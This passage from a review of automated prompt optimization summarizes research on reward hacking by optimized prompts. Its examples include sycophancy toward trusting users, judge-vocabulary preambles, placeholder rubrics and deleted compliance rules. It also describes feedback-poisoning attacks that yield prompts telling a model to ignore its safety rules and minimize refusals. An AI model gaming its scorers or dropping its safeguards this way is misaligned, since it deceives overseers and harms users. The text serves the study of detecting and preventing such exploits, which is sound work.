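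Ordinary prompts can also produce rare bad outputs without any search. Zhao and colleagues had a small language model complete the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of completions containing offensive words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, then hardly at all, because the model rarely produced such completions and so received little direct correction. Even rare failures matter for a widely used chatbot, because an output with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about 1,000 times in a billion requests.

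## Prompts rewritten by a language model to raise a score

Developers can also have a language model rewrite a prompt, using the scores of earlier versions as feedback. The exploits this finds are usually ordinary sentences, so a person may notice them before the prompt is used.

### The GEPA loop

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimizer of that name, short for Genetic-Pareto. In outline, it works in four steps:

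1. Give a frozen model, the executor, a system prompt (instructions that apply to every task) and run it on many training examples.
2. Score each response.
3. Give the examples, responses and scores to a second model, the optimizer, which proposes a better system prompt.
4. Repeat, keeping the prompts that score best.

The optimizer can also receive the executor's reasoning, its tool calls and the details behind a score, such as a compiler's error messages. It may then be able to work out what to change from one failed attempt, whereas reinforcement learning usually learns only from a numerical score.

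The rewritten prompts are readable because a language model proposes them, and language models normally write fluent text. The score doesn't favour readable prompts, but gibberish rarely becomes a candidate for selection. Gradient-guided token searches don't have this filter, so they can produce gibberish.

An optimizer can exploit a scorer's error without understanding it. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, removed the analysis step from this kind of search. A frozen model wrote each prompt from a few random training examples, without seeing how earlier prompts had scored, and the search kept the prompt that did best. Across six tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, this matched GEPA's average accuracy of about 61% with 55% fewer model runs, though GEPA was 6 points better on questions that require facts from several documents. Chen measured only task performance, but the same search would keep an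 exploit the model happened to write if it scored well.

Some optimizers use comparisons instead of scores. In *PrefPO*, one model compares two prompts and gives feedback, and another improves the prompt that lost. The objective is then the first model's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

### Prompts that state the exploit

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether people can find exploits by reading optimized prompts. They built three environments with deliberate flaws in the reward.

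| Environment | Task | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and answering correctly otherwise |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Replying to users who describe false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who have trusted AI advice uncritically in the past, but not with sceptical ones |
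| Word Chain | Linking words through common phrases, then criticizing the result | Claiming that every link is valid, because a language model grades the work and reads the criticism |

In Hinted MMLU, a model that follows every hint and answers 80% of the other questions correctly would score 90%, but only 40% of its answers would be right.

Developers often look for reward hacking by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll compared this method with reading prompts optimized by GEPA. They trained other models with reinforcement learning in the same environments, then checked whether each prompt described the exploit and whether the trained models' reasoning mentioned it. In all three environments, a large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit, while trained models that hacked about as often mentioned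 it less consistently.

One prompt from Targeted Sycophancy told the executor to search its memories of the user for signs of trust or scepticism. It was then to tell sceptical users that there was no scientific evidence for their suspicion, and trusting users that the suspicion was true, with references to covert surveillance or quantum mechanics. The trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's idea, but they very rarely mentioned that their answer depended on how trusting the user was.

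The environments in this comparison favoured prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. Exploits in programming tasks usually take planning, which makes them easier to find in a chain of thought. A prompt still has the advantage of being a single document that applies to every task. A trained model writes new reasoning each time, so a rare task can bring out a strategy nobody has read about.

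### Removing the exploit from the prompt

If the strategy is in the text, a developer can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll tested this, which they call prompt sanitization, by having a language model remove only the lines that described reward hacking. In general, the proxy score and the hacking rate fell, while true performance rose. The optimized prompts had mixed exploits with useful advice, such as how to find the best answer, and the advice remained. Sanitizing a shortened version of the sycophancy prompt removed the sorting of users but kept the suggestions to cite psychology and recommend therapy.

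In a few cases, sanitization removed the main description of an exploit but left lines that still encouraged it:

- Some prompts contained examples of the exploit without explaining it.
- Some hints in Hinted MMLU were fake scripts that appeared to grade the answer. A line that described the executor as a logic engine interacting with a grading script made it copy the script's answer more often.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, a line recommending jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the executor support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

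Hacking still fell in these cases, but not to zero. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably spot such lines, though they used a language model to do the sanitizing. The jargon line would be easy to mistake for advice about style.

An optimized prompt can also leave out an exploit that the executor already uses. An early version of the Word Chain task asked for ruthless criticism, but the executor often wrote none even before optimization, so the optimizer didn't need to tell it to skip the criticism. The optimizer had to write this exploit into the prompt only after the researchers demanded as many objections as possible to each link.

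Sanitization therefore depends on what the executor does without the deleted lines. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that models sometimes cheated at puzzle games even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. By contrast, *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two models trained by reinforcement learning with a particular line in the prompt throughout. Both learned to exploit a loophole nearly 100% of the time, but they almost stopped when the researchers removed the line for testing. So even behaviour stored in the weights can depend on one line of the prompt, but a developer has to test whether it does.

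In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as training with reinforcement learning did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, and the prompt optimizer, GEPA, makes a few large changes while training makes many small ones. They narrowed the gap by giving GEPA sample responses from a teacher, a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. The responses helped even without the teacher's reasoning.

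A developer could use this variant to find out what a trained model has learned. But if the prompted executor scores lower than the teacher, the prompt may omit some of the teacher's strategies, possibly including exploits.

### A prompt full of the judge's vocabulary

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports exploits that nobody planted. For several months, Wahi ran automated prompt optimization on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In the compliance work, an agent had to decide whether a contract clause broke the rules, quote the problematic text and explain the problem. A language model judge compared the agent's explanation with a human reviewer's.

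The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms, so the optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt to make every explanation begin with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The scorer was at fault, because the frozen model was only following a clear instruction. The percentages are rough, since the compliance suites had at most 19 cases each. If each figure describes a single suite, 23.1% must be 3 cases out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15.

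In two other incidents, optimizers exploited the system around the judge. In an early prototype, an optimizer rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, replacing the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned no usable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. These 3s were closer on average to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system selected the prompt with the placeholder.

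In the second incident, faulty software had labelled some rule-breaking contracts as compliant. The agent lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. This raised the score but made the agent worse at the job.

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge. Four rounds of changes to its instructions, such as stricter definitions and caps on scores for known defects, didn't make it match the reference ratings more often. Making it write its reasons before the score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is five more matches among 54 repositories, but only three more than the original judge had, so the evidence that this helps is weak.

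### Corrupted feedback

Someone can also deliberately mislead an optimizer that trusts its feedback. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) started from a one-line system prompt and revised it over 50 steps. In most runs they used TextGrad, in which a language model improves a prompt through written feedback. GPT-4.1 was both the executor and the optimizer. In all but one run, every training request was harmful. The researchers measured the share of 300 other harmful requests that the executor fulfilled, and they report that share for the worst prompt from any step.

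| Feedback that the optimizer received | Start | Worst prompt | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Correctness score from the same reward model | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Score from a second reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Harmfulness score in place of helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Helpfulness score, with fake scores in the requests | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
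| The same, with only 10% harmful requests | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| The same, with the requests clearly marked | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Correctness score, with fake scores in the requests | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The harmfulness row assumes an attacker who controls the scorer, but planting fake scores requires only the ability to send requests. The attacker adds a line of made-up feedback to each request, with a score of 10 where a harmful answer is likely and 0 where it isn't, and the optimizer processes the line as real feedback. As a defence, the researchers put tags around each request to separate its text from genuine scores, which cut the increase from 0.23 to 0.07.

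The second and third rows may matter more for ordinary developers, because nobody tampered with those scores. When optimizing the helpfulness score, the optimizer added safety instructions to the prompt after the first batch of requests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this score also partly measures harmlessness. The correctness score apparently doesn't, and optimizing it raised the score slightly, from 0.51 to an average of 0.55, while the share of harmful requests that the executor fulfilled more than tripled.

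If true quality includes refusing harmful requests, this is reward hacking by an input search against a learned reward model. The conditions were extreme, though, because all the requests were harmful, which isn't the case in normal traffic.

The resulting prompts were easy to read. One of the worst told the executor to ignore its internal safety rules, and another told it to minimize refusals. A reviewer who read either would probably have rejected it.

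### Whether reinforcement learning finds more loopholes

Wahi's framework paper cites three comparisons of prompt search with reinforcement learning. GEPA, a prompt search method, reportedly achieved strong results with fewer attempts than reinforcement learning. *Naive Prompt Optimization*, by Chang and Chen (2026), found that a simpler prompt search was competitive but that reinforcement learning did better on some tasks. These two studies measured task performance, and only the third counted loopholes.

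In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. A language model received the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan to score well, without being told to look for loopholes. Another language model acted as the simulator, turning the plan into actions and calculating the outcome. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, so the model had to find a new one.

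The researchers trained a model with 30 billion weights by reinforcement learning. They compared it with three methods that kept the weights fixed and used the same number of attempts:

- **Best-of-n** made all its attempts in one batch, without learning which loopholes had closed.
- **IterPrompt** added the growing list of new rules to the prompt after each round.
- **EvoPrompt** had a language model combine and alter earlier candidates.

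The table shows the results for the 32 real regulations.

| Method | Known loopholes matched by the first strategy | Known loopholes matched in total | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 61.3% | 90.9% |
| Best-of-n | 33.8% | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| EvoPrompt | 43.4% | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| IterPrompt | 31.9% | 42.8% | 79.3% |

Reinforcement learning found the most exploits, but best-of-n found nearly 90% as many without changing any weights. The same study's often-cited 25-fold gap in score between reinforcement learning and IterPrompt comes from one example about social-media engagement, and Wahi warns against treating it as a general multiplier.

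Liu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning found more new loopholes. On the 20 rule sets with fictional settings, 32.6% of its distinct strategies matched no known loophole, compared with 24.9% for IterPrompt. But some of these strategies might not exploit any loophole, so this is weaker evidence than the counts of known loopholes.

None of the fixed-weight methods worked like GEPA, where a model studies scored responses and writes better instructions. The closest evidence on that approach is Biddulph and Carroll's finding that reinforcement learning earned more reward in two of three environments. Chen's audit also found a small advantage for reinforcement learning. When it also trained the model that wrote the prompts, scores rose by 2.3 points on open-ended tasks and 1.8 points on MMLU, with no clear difference on classification. Prompt search may therefore find somewhat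 fewer exploits than weight training for the same effort, but a simple exploit like using the judge's vocabulary takes little searching to find.

### What reading a prompt catches

Readable prompts help most when an exploit has to be spelled out in the prompt. They help less when the harmful line looks harmless, or when the exploit comes from somewhere other than the prompt's text. A developer can also score the prompt on cases the optimizer never received, or have a different scorer judge the results. These checks would catch different failures.

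| Exploit | Reading the prompt | Held-out cases, same scorer | Independent measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing only with trusting users | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Preamble of the judge's favourite terms | Shows the preamble, but not that it is useless | Misses it | Catches it |
| Placeholder in place of a rubric | Catches it | Probably misses it | Catches it |
| Deleted tax rules | Catches it if the reader knows the rules | Misses it if the labels have the same error | Catches it |
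| Answers copied from stored files | Misses it | Misses it if those answers are stored too | Catches it if the agent can't reach the files |
| Prompt fitted to a few training cases | Sometimes catches it | Catches it | Catches it on new cases |

Testing on held-out cases with the same scorer mainly catches prompts that do well only on the examples used to select them. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search raised accuracy on reasoning tasks from 0.40 to 0.80 on the examples it used for selection, but only from 0.20 to 0.50 on a separate test set. Chance alone can produce a gap like this. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 50%, and a developer tests each on a different set of 50 cases. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, so the highest of the 20 will be about 13 points too high on average.

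A judge that overrates certain words will overrate them in new cases too. According to Wahi's framework paper, new inputs and new evaluators solve different problems. Wahi discovered the vocabulary exploit by also measuring how precisely the agent identified defects, a measure the preamble couldn't change.

Held-out sets are also often too small. Most of Wahi's had four to eight cases, so a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 points. Wahi defends only one claim of general improvement. It comes from a suite of 100 cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change a result by one case. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) points out that a test set also loses its independence when a developer keeps adjusting the prompt after checking results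 on it.

Wahi adds canaries, test cases that no honest agent can pass, to catch exploits that involve neither the prompt's wording nor the scorer's preferences. The idea came from a suite of 47 contracts that accidentally included a faulty case, whose official answer treated a full stop as a serious violation. Agents with access to stored results scored 47 out of 47, including the faulty case, because they had found the answers in a file. Without file access, the same setup scored 68.1%. The prompt might have looked normal to a reviewer. A canary only catches agents that copy its answer, so an agent that cheated only on other cases could avoid detection.
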